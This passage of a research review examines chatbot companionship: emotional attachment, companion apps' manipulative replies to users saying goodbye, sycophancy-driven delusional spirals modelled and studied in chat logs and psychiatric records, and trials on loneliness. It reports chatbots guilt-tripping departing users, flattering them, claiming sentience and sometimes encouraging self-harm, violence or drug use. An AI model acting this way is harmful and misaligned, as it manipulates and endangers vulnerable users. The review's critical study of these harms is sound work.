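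In interviews with 14 Replika users, some said they kept the app open while they worked, and others had made it part of lunch or bedtime. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) studied Reddit posts and comments by ChatGPT users and traced compulsive use largely to ChatGPT's constant availability and emotional validation. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction, but that figure is a poor guide to how common the problem is, because the researchers had searched for posts about flattery and related subjects.

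This kind of evidence relies on users' explanations of their own habits, which may be wrong. Search engines are also available all night, but few people become attached to them. Availability probably matters mainly in combination with the other causes, because it lets people keep chatting when they might otherwise have called a friend or gone to sleep.

### Commercial incentives and the difficult goodbye

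Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, so they gain when users stay longer. Three of the five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined give users virtual currency for opening the app each day, and two give it for turning on notifications. Three of the five also assign levels to the user's relationship with the character, and reaching a higher level can unlock more "intimacy".

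*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers ran 200 conversations on each of six apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four rounds of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply was emotionally manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye.

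The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, averaging 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, a well-being app owned by a public benefit corporation, did it in none of its 200 conversations.

To test whether these lines work, the team had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting. After a plain farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the companion said it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics, which included guilt and a role-played grab at the arm, each led to about 0.9 to 1.6 messages.

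Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reported that manipulative replies to users who said they were leaving increased engagement by up to 14-fold, or 80 extra seconds. Curiosity and anger explained some of the increase, but enjoyment explained none of it. Among those who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely, as they might with a person who wouldn't let them go.

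In a final experiment, people who read the guilt-inducing or coercive lines said they would be more likely to give up the app. The "one more thing" line did not have this effect, although it kept people online longest. A company that simply tested which farewell kept users online without driving them away would probably end up using that line.

These participants had met the companion only 15 minutes earlier, so they were not attached to it. In a follow-up, the tactic worked just as well after a five-minute chat. It makes people stay longer, but nobody has shown that it creates a bond. Its reach is also limited, because only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three real-world datasets included a goodbye, though the share was higher in long conversations.

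### Deliberate design and accidents of training

*Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa, 2026) describes flattery as one of the engaging properties that technology companies designed. The evidence on training suggests a less deliberate process, in which raters slightly favour agreement or a developer rewards empathy, and optimisation amplifies that preference. Ifländer and colleagues argue more generally that optimisation can lead to emotional harm even when nobody built the system to engage with feelings. This is a fair account of how sycophancy arises, but a weaker excuse for leaving it in place once a company has measured it.

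Daily rewards, relationship levels and a diary written in the companion's name are deliberate, because someone had to build them. The wording of replies is harder to trace to a source, because it may reflect the model's original training, later tuning, the operator's hidden instructions or a character description that another user wrote. Of the 171 anthropomorphic features that Rauh and colleagues recorded, 67 were in the interface and 84 in text the model had generated, and the team could not separate the two in the other 20.

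It is also unclear whether companies intend their chatbots to plead with users who say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the contrast between Flourish, which made no such pleas, and the other five apps to what each app is designed for. Flourish shows that an operator can avoid these pleas, but the audit couldn't reveal whether anyone at the other companies had asked for them. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI offer many characters, often written by users, and a line in which the companion grabs the user's arm reads like ordinary role-play fiction. A model trained to prolong conversations could also learn to plead without being told to. Users feel the same pressure to stay whether or not anyone intended it, so a legal ban that required proof of intent could miss many of these pleas.

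### What users value in these bonds

Many users don't see their attachment as a fault in themselves or in the product. About half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to the Harvard Gazette. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users' posts on Reddit became sadder, and some said their companion had lost its whole personality. De Freitas reports that people who had thought of the chatbot as an attachment figure were especially likely to long for its return. When asked to imagine losing various things, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and a pet was the only thing they expected to mourn more. These users blame the company for the harm it caused by changing someone they loved.

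In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, participants who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to report that it had helped their relationships with friends and family. De Freitas therefore wants companies to keep the steady availability and empathy that make such bonds valuable, but to remove simulated distress, guilt and abrupt personality changes.

The bond that users value may not be good for them, just as participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the adviser that left them less willing to apologise. But breaking the bond still takes away something they value, and anyone proposing to break it has to take that loss into account.

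### Is "addiction" the right word?

Some users describe their own chatbot use as an addiction. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one of them called r/ChatbotAddiction, and found relapse and recovery among the most common themes. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) defends the term and classes the problem as a behavioural addiction, like compulsive gaming. It distinguishes people who escape into role-play, people who depend on a simulated companion and people who cannot stop pursuing one question after another. It also describes cases as relatively rare.

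Guingrich and Graziano's trial seems to suggest the opposite. They paid people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either with Replika or on word games such as Wordle. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the payments stopped, 40 of the 65 word-game players who responded (62%) had kept playing for at least a few days, compared with 14 of 65 Replika users (22%). For most people, then, three weeks with a companion chatbot does not create a habit, let alone an addiction.

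The result is much weaker evidence about the people who post on r/ChatbotAddiction, because they sought out a chatbot, while the trial's participants were assigned one. The sample was also too small to rule out a rare problem. If one user in a hundred became compulsive, a group of 65 would be slightly more likely than not to contain none. And continued use is a poor measure of addiction, since someone can do a crossword every morning for 30 years without having a problem. A better measure is whether people keep going when they want to stop, or when it is harming their sleep, work or friendships.

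People can also become attached to a chatbot without losing control over their use of it. In a five-week study of 149 people that Guingrich and Graziano cite, those who used a chatbot socially every day grew more attached to it but not more dependent on it. "Addiction" may suit someone who repeatedly deletes an app and reinstalls it within days. But it is a bad name for the affection that many more users feel, and it implies a diagnosis that few of the people in these studies have received. "Emotional overreliance" describes the compulsive cases without implying a diagnosis.

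## How can a long conversation strengthen a delusion?

The agreement, memory and constant availability that attach people to chatbots can also strengthen a false belief. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed even when the evidence contradicts it. Psychosis is broader and can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking. The press often uses the term "AI psychosis", but *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that this is not an established diagnosis. "Delusional spiral" is a safer name for a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce a false belief, because it leaves the user's diagnosis open.

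*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. In early 2025 he began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

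### The proposed feedback loop

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) argues that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. The user voices a suspicion, and the chatbot validates it and adds detail. The user takes the reply as outside confirmation because it is fluent and confident and seems to come from a knowledgeable companion. The user then writes back with more certainty, and these messages become part of the text that the model continues, so its next reply tends to go further.

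Other people would normally interrupt a growing suspicion by doubting it or getting bored of it. A socially anxious person who comes to prefer the chatbot's company loses those chances to test the belief. Some people also need less evidence than others to become convinced. Dohnány and colleagues point to research in which people with psychosis formed overconfident beliefs from very little information.

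Researchers tested this feedback loop by having two copies of a small OpenAI model talk to each other. One played a user who suspected that colleagues had left them out of a lunch, and the other played the chatbot. Across 300 ten-turn conversations, paranoia in either party's message predicted more paranoia in the other's next one. This shows that the loop can occur between two language models, but it is weak evidence about people. The researchers had also instructed some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia.

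### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

Even a careful, rational person could fall into such a loop. Chandra and colleagues tested this with a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly from what she believes about the chatbot.

Suppose a woman wonders whether the phone mast near her home is making people ill. In fact it is harmless. She starts undecided, at 50%. Each round of the conversation then has four steps:

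1. She voices an opinion. The surer she is that the mast is harmful, the more often she says so: at 60% confidence, she says it six times in ten.
2. The chatbot finds two relevant reports. Each may point towards harm or towards safety. Because the mast is harmless, each report has a 60% chance of pointing to safety and a 40% chance of pointing to harm. If the mast were harmful, the chances would be the other way round.
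3. The chatbot chooses what to tell her. An impartial reply passes on one of the two reports at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to make it up. The model's main setting, π, is the share of replies that are sycophantic.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds by the probability of hearing this report if the mast is harmful, divided by its probability if the mast is safe. A report of harm therefore multiplies her odds by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and a report of safety divides them by 1.5. Her confidence depends only on how many more alarming reports than reassuring ones she has heard.

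| Alarming reports minus reassuring ones | Odds that the mast is harmful | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
| 9 | 38 to 1 | 97.5% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |

If she opens with her fear and the chatbot always flatters her, the first reply raises her confidence in it to 60%. She is then more likely to voice the fear again, and so to hear another alarming report. Twelve such replies in a row make her more than 99% sure of something false. Her logic is sound at every step, and her only mistake is to treat the replies as evidence about the mast when they just reflect her own opinion.

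A chatbot that only agrees with its user can make her certain of a falsehood or, if she happens to open with a doubt, of the truth. Chance early in the conversation decides which. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the falsehood. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that always flattered. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

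A chatbot that made up reports at random also misled some users, but fewer than one whose errors followed the user's opinion, because random errors partly cancel out instead of accumulating.

### Why truthful replies and warnings do not remove the effect

Stopping the chatbot from inventing things lowers the rate of spirals in the model, but a chatbot that states only truths can still choose which truths to state. Only 40% of reports point to harm, but with two reports to choose from, the chatbot can find a genuine report of harm 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). When the woman voices doubt, it can find a reassuring one 84% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.4).

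At the start, therefore, truthful flattery still tends to move her towards the truth. But this changes as she grows more fearful, because she voices her fear more often. With these numbers and a chatbot that always flatters, the average reply pushes her further into the false belief once her confidence in it passes about 71%. Three more alarming reports than reassuring ones are enough to take her there.

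Another remedy is to warn her that the chatbot may be sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who knows this and tries to work out both how sycophantic it is and whether the mast is harmful. Such users went wrong much less often. But when the chatbot agrees with her, she can't tell whether it is flattering her or the evidence supports her, since an impartial chatbot would sometimes agree too. If only some replies are flattery, the others still carry information, so she would be wrong to ignore them all, and an unlucky run of agreement will look like honest evidence.

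Warned users were therefore most at risk from moderate flattery. Their rate of delusional spirals was significantly raised when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. It fell once the share reached about 60%, because flattery that frequent is easier to detect. When the two remedies were combined, truthful flattery misled warned users more often than invented flattery did, probably because selected facts are harder to detect than invented ones.

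The remaining increases were small in some of these simulations, but small increases still matter for products with hundreds of millions of users. Real people may also do worse than the ideal reasoner. Torres kept spiralling into delusion even after he began to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him.

### The assumptions behind the result

The woman in the model has no source of information except the chatbot. Independent evidence would move her beliefs back towards the truth, so the model fits an isolated user much better than one who talks to other people about the same worry. She also counts every reply as new evidence, whereas a real user might notice that the tenth reply resembles the first.

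The 50% starting point also matters. Chandra and colleagues say, correctly, that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the number of spirals without changing the pattern. But someone who gave a bizarre idea one chance in a thousand would need 29 more confirming replies than contrary ones to reach 99%, and under the model's rule would hardly ever bring the idea up. The model therefore explains well how an open question becomes a conviction, but not why an accountant would begin to wonder whether the universe is false.

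Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a similar mathematical result, then tested it by asking 557 adults to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess and received another example. If the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12, the narrow guess seems right and the participant doesn't learn that the rule is broader.

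In a five-minute number puzzle, 29.5% of participants found the rule when the examples they saw had no connection to their guess. When an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 chose the examples without instructions on which to pick, 5.9% did. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. Solving a number puzzle is very different from having a delusion, and participants had no emotional stake in the answer. But the study confirms the central step of the theory in real people, that examples chosen to fit a guess make them surer without bringing them closer to the truth.

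### What 19 users' chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many came to the study through the Human Line Project, a support group for such users. Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o, the model whose sycophantic update OpenAI withdrew.

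The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing romantic interest or dismissing contrary evidence. A language model then applied the codes to every message.

Moore and colleagues found at least one marker of sycophancy in most chatbot messages, giving the share as above 70% in one passage and above 80% in another. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages, telling one person that an insight was the kind that becomes a multibillion-dollar product. It implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages.

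Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Across both user and chatbot messages, more than 45% showed some sign of delusion, a count that includes related themes such as machine consciousness. About half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel. One user started by asking for fiction and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

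After either party expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed sentience, it was more than 50% longer. The analysis can't show whether these messages kept people talking or whether people who were already absorbed both talked for longer and drew more such replies from the chatbot.

The chatbots responded inconsistently when users expressed thoughts of self-harm or violence. In response to 69 messages expressing suicidal or self-harming thoughts, they discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users wrote of violence towards others, the chatbots discouraged it in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%, though one passage in the study gives the rate of encouragement as 17%.

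These figures describe severe cases and don't show how common such cases are. The 19 people came forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, and the team left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The study also had no logs from satisfied users of the same models for comparison, so it is unclear whether 37.5% is an unusual amount of flattery or was typical of GPT-4o.

The coding is also only moderately reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the language model's agreement with the human majority was 0.57, and the humans' agreement with one another was 0.61. For one code, whether the chatbot misrepresented its abilities, the language model scored 0.08, so its counts for that code are nearly useless. The coding of suicidal and violent messages is more reliable, because two researchers checked every message the language model had flagged.

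### Who leads whom

A chatbot that only echoed a user's delusion could produce the same sort of messages as one that strengthened it. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two by looking at the order of messages. They used logs from 19 people recruited through similar channels and marked whether each message endorsed a delusion. They then built a statistical model that predicts each message from earlier ones, whose influence fades over time. When they removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, it fitted the conversations much worse.

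A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once, while the chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and lasted longer. The largest effect overall was the chatbot's on itself. On average, its own earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion. This makes sense because the chatbot writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, so if it has already called a user a prophet, the most consistent next reply treats the user as one.

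This result suggests that sycophancy is only part of the problem. A chatbot that stopped deferring to the user could still sustain a delusion by staying consistent with its own earlier messages.

But timing is weaker evidence than an experiment. A third factor, such as a week without sleep, might make the user more delusional and also change what the user and the chatbot talk about, and some of this would appear in the model as influence. The labels are also noisy, since human raters disagreed with the software on about a third of the user messages it marked as delusional. And what someone types may differ from what they believe. Morrin and colleagues warn that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes those who say least.

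### Patients in psychiatric records

Medical records give more direct evidence of a person's condition. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. Clinicians' notes from September 2022 to June 2025 were compatible with harm from chatbot use in 38 patients. Delusions were the most common problem, in 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm and by eating disorders. Notes on 32 patients described apparently constructive uses, such as talking through problems or easing loneliness.

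In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, 0.013% of the total, with a diagnosed psychotic disorder that chatbot use had made worse, according to their notes.

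Both counts are probably too low, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots and the searches could find only what the clinicians recorded. Neither count gives a rate for the general public, because most people never enter a psychiatric clinic.

Bergson and colleagues sorted the 28 cases by the chatbot's role. In 18, it was an "amplifier" that worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In six, AI was the "object" of the delusion. In three, the chatbot was a "catalyst" that brought on new symptoms in someone previously healthy. One case fitted no category. The researchers made these judgements from notes, using a rating system that nobody has clinically validated.

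Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 18% of psychotic patients who had used chatbots harmlessly. Yet 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, so most were not new to mental illness. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be particularly vulnerable in the early phase of a psychotic illness. But doctors may ask more questions about a first episode, which would exaggerate the difference.

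In individual case reports, a chatbot's effect can be hard to separate from other causes. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a report on a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she was communicating with a dead relative. ChatGPT had told her she was not crazy. She had also gone two nights without sleep, was taking stimulants, and had a history of depression and anxiety.

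Another report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026), describes a 19-year-old man in his first psychotic episode who confided in a chatbot he called Noah. The chatbot supported his fear that medicines were poisons, and he stopped taking his antipsychotic. He improved after doctors switched him to a long-acting injection and helped him rebuild his human relationships. The clinicians judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors in his deterioration, not the primary cause.

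### Cause, amplifier or subject matter?

People have long built delusions around the technology of their day. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 account of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, and later patients had delusions about radio and television. On this view, someone who thinks ChatGPT has chosen him as a prophet would have fallen ill anyway and believed that something else had chosen him. Mehta and colleagues add that contradicting a delusion often fails, so an encouraging reply may do no more harm than a correction.

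In some cases, the chatbot is surely only a backdrop to the delusion. Besides the 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, Bergson and colleagues found another 28 whose delusions involved AI but whose notes recorded no chatbot use. But a chatbot can give a user new arguments for a private theory, or agree with a patient that his medicine is poison, which television could not do. The order of messages in the chat logs is also evidence that chatbots are not always just a backdrop.

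The evidence that chatbots worsen existing illness is stronger. This was the most common pattern at Vanderbilt, the Danish records are consistent with it, and the mathematical model shows how an existing suspicion can harden. The main weakness is that cause and effect could be reversed. Psychosis often gets worse on its own, and a person who is becoming ill may stay up all night with a chatbot because of the illness. None of the clinical studies can show what would have happened to the same patients without a chatbot.

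Whether chatbots can make a healthy person psychotic is much less certain. Torres's history and the three catalyst cases suggest that this may happen. But chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so some people will have a first psychotic episode during heavy use by coincidence. Others may have had an unnoticed susceptibility. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that the user's vulnerability and the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements work together. If so, causing an illness is hard to distinguish from worsening one, because a chatbot could trigger an episode that would otherwise have come years later or not at all.

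*The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots either cause psychosis or make it worse. That standard of proof is fair, but a doctor can advise a patient on weaker evidence. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who leads the Danish research group, raised the possibility of chatbot-related delusions in 2023. He told Fortune (2026) that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Worsening is likely enough, and serious enough, to justify warning these patients before cause is established.

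Researchers can't ethically try to induce delusions in volunteers. Morrin and colleagues propose collecting transcripts from consenting patients and linking them to hospital admissions, medication changes and episodes of self-harm. They also suggest supervised, low-risk experiments that vary how sycophantic a chatbot is and measure how certain people become, whether they still consider contrary evidence, and how they sleep that night.

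## Does relying on a chatbot leave people better or worse off?

Most people who confide in a chatbot show no sign of a delusional spiral. In trials, the average user felt less lonely for a short time after a conversation but had changed little, for better or worse, after a few weeks. Heavy users tend to be unhappier than light users, though nobody has established that chatbots are the cause.

Whether a chatbot helps also depends on what it replaces. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin (2026) argues that a chatbot's effect is the difference between how a person fares after using it and how they would have fared doing whatever they would otherwise have done. An hour with Replika may be better than an hour of brooding but worse than an hour with a friend. A trial's result therefore depends on what the comparison group did as well as on the chatbot.

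### Relief after one conversation

The clearest evidence of benefit comes from short experiments. Tappin describes several from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024). In one, the researchers randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell about equally in the chatbot and stranger groups and did not fall in the other two. In another, talking to GPT-4 reduced loneliness more than writing in a journal did.

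In a third experiment, which lasted a week, people who talked to the chatbot every day reported less loneliness on most days than people who had no such task. But according to De Freitas, the relief did not build up from one session to the next, so someone could feel better after each chat and be just as lonely before the next one.

The relief came mainly from feeling heard (sensing that the chatbot had understood and cared) and much less from how well the chatbot kept the conversation going. Psychologists usually think that only other people can make someone feel heard.

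Tappin has reservations about the study's design and analysis, and notes that it did not compare the chatbot with time spent with friends or family. An anonymous stranger is a fairly easy standard to meet. Li, Folk and colleagues used a harder one in a trial that De Freitas reviews. They compared texting a supportive chatbot every day with texting a randomly chosen human peer, and found that texting the peer reduced loneliness more.

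De Freitas points out that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. This could have put it at an unfair disadvantage. De Freitas also notes that participants had briefly met their peer in person. That seems less of a flaw, because the chance to meet is part of what human company offers.

People's preferences matter too. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to text with one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their preference.

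The researchers used GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the next. People who wanted a chatbot and got one rated the conversation more highly than people who talked to a human did. Those who wanted a human but got a chatbot mostly rated the conversation no better than people who talked to a human did. A language model graded the chatbot's replies as equally empathetic in both groups, so the difference seems to lie in how people received them. Studies of people who sought out a chatbot may therefore overstate its value to those who use one only because nobody else is available.

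### Weeks of daily use

A 21-day trial by Guingrich and Graziano compared the chatbot Replika with word games. Of the 183 participants, 155 completed it. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which includes a sense of belonging and satisfaction with time spent with others. After one and two weeks, the Replika users wanted company and support more than the word-game players did, but that difference was gone by day 21.

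With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only fairly large effects, of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another, and researchers often call an effect of 0.2 small. The result makes a dramatic change in the average user unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

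The trial is also a reason for caution about users' own accounts. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to say it had helped their relationships, but they did not score significantly higher on the separate social health questionnaire. The questionnaire may have missed a real improvement, or people who liked Replika may have overestimated how much it helped.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a larger trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. These assignments had no significant effect on loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.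 Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial compares types of conversation and can't show whether people would have been better off without the chatbot.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot sought a relationship. They identified a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponded to relationship-seeking. Adding the pattern made the model joke, claim to have feelings and talk about itself more, while subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They could therefore adjust the model's warmth in small steps, much as a drug trial varies the dose.

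They assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned some people to discuss emotional and personal matters and others to debate British policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had just one conversation and returned a month later.

The warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. For social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, it was 0.04, with a margin of error of 0.06. These results are much more informative than null results from a small trial, because they rule out all but very small average effects over a month.

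People felt slightly more positive after talking to a relationship-seeking version than to a relationship-avoiding one, by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but this advantage shrank over the month. They also found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging over time. In the first session, they rated these versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only four points.

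Attachment, by contrast, grew. People became sadder about their conversations ending, especially those with a relationship-seeking version, who also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version, somewhat warmer than the typical model released in 2025, and the warmest version was less appealing.

Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern with addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. By their measure, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When they compared emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking version to political conversations with a relationship-avoiding one, the estimate was one more for every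 11.

The finding is a warning sign, but it does not show that one user in 23 became dependent. The researchers inferred "wanting" from participants' sadness when conversations ended. That sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and some of it may have been an ordinary reaction to the end of a daily routine.

People who discussed emotional matters with the chatbot ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, the emotional group was no worse off and the policy group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed benefit more than direct harm. The comparison with the single-conversation group is less reliable because participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

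All three trials measured average effects on volunteers who used a chatbot for a limited time each day. A serious effect on one person in a thousand would barely change the average, and results from ten minutes of use a day may not apply to people who chat through the night.

### Why heavy users tend to be unhappier

Fang and colleagues found that participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever type of conversation they had been assigned. The trial did not randomly assign the amount of use beyond the daily minimum, so heavier use may not have caused the worse outcomes. A breakup, for example, may make someone feel lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT for longer. Heavy use is therefore a useful warning sign, but the finding does not show that cutting down would help.

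Much of the other evidence on heavy or dependent use has the same weakness. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covered 119 papers, 36 of them on dependence. It found that problematic use, marked by emotional dependence and withdrawal, was associated with symptoms of mental illness. The Chinese study of adolescents described earlier found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. So some of this association probably arises because unhappy people seek out chatbots.

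A companion may also satisfy one social need without relieving loneliness. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 people who used AI for social purposes into five groups, from those who treated it mainly as a tool to those with an intimate bond. People with closer bonds felt more strongly that the relationship gave them care, closeness and belonging, but loneliness differed only slightly between the groups. Because the survey was done only once, it can't show whether the people with the closest bonds would have been lonelier without their chatbot.

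### Do chatbots displace other people?

One explanation for the link between heavy use and lower well-being is the displacement hypothesis, which holds that people give a chatbot time and attention they would otherwise give to other people, whose company does them more good. This is plausible, but an hour with a chatbot might instead replace an hour of television.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, tested the idea over a much longer period than the trials did. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, how far they used them for companionship and how much they told the chatbots about themselves.

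People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and also to use them more for companionship and confide in them more. Those with higher use at the second survey reported lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial well-being. Initial use had no significant direct link with later well-being, but it had a significant indirect link through continued use, which was associated with lower well-being.

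These indirect associations were very small. Someone whose initial use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to have well-being 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower through this route, which is about a twentieth of a point on the survey's life-satisfaction question.

The displacement route had a similar strength. More intensive chatbot use was associated with less time with other people in person (−0.17), and more time with people was associated with higher well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of about −0.02. Once Zhang and colleagues accounted for time with other people, the direct link between chatbot use and well-being was no longer significant. These results are consistent with chatbot use displacing time with other people.

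Other explanations would also fit this result. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and well-being, so they can't show that chatbot use rose before social contact fell. Someone who moved to a new city during the year might have lost touch with friends, become unhappier and then turned to Character.AI. Adjusting for well-being at the start doesn't rule this out, because the change came later.

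The study also lost 62.9% of its participants, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. People who had used chatbots more intensively were less likely to return, while those with lower initial well-being were more likely to. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their analysis for these differences, but no adjustment can fully account for the people they lost. Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether, so many people who start using chatbots for companionship don't continue for even a year.

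Zhang and colleagues cite Folk and Dunn (2026) and other studies that associate using companion chatbots with greater loneliness. As with depression, the association alone does not show which came first. To find out, researchers need to measure both repeatedly and check which changes first.

Experiments provide better evidence that chatbots change people's preferences. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, Shi and colleagues asked participants before and after whether they would choose AI, a human or both to discuss personal issues. Among people assigned to personal topics, the share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Both shares barely changed among those assigned to non-personal topics. Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, the personal conversations probably caused the shift.

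In the earlier experiments, even five minutes with a chatbot made people more likely to say they would choose one over a human stranger next time (70.1%, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger). But most people in the month-long trial still wanted to talk to humans, and the type of conversation had no significant effect on how much they socialised with real people. The evidence therefore supports displacement more in what people say they want than in what they do, though a month may be too short for habits to change.

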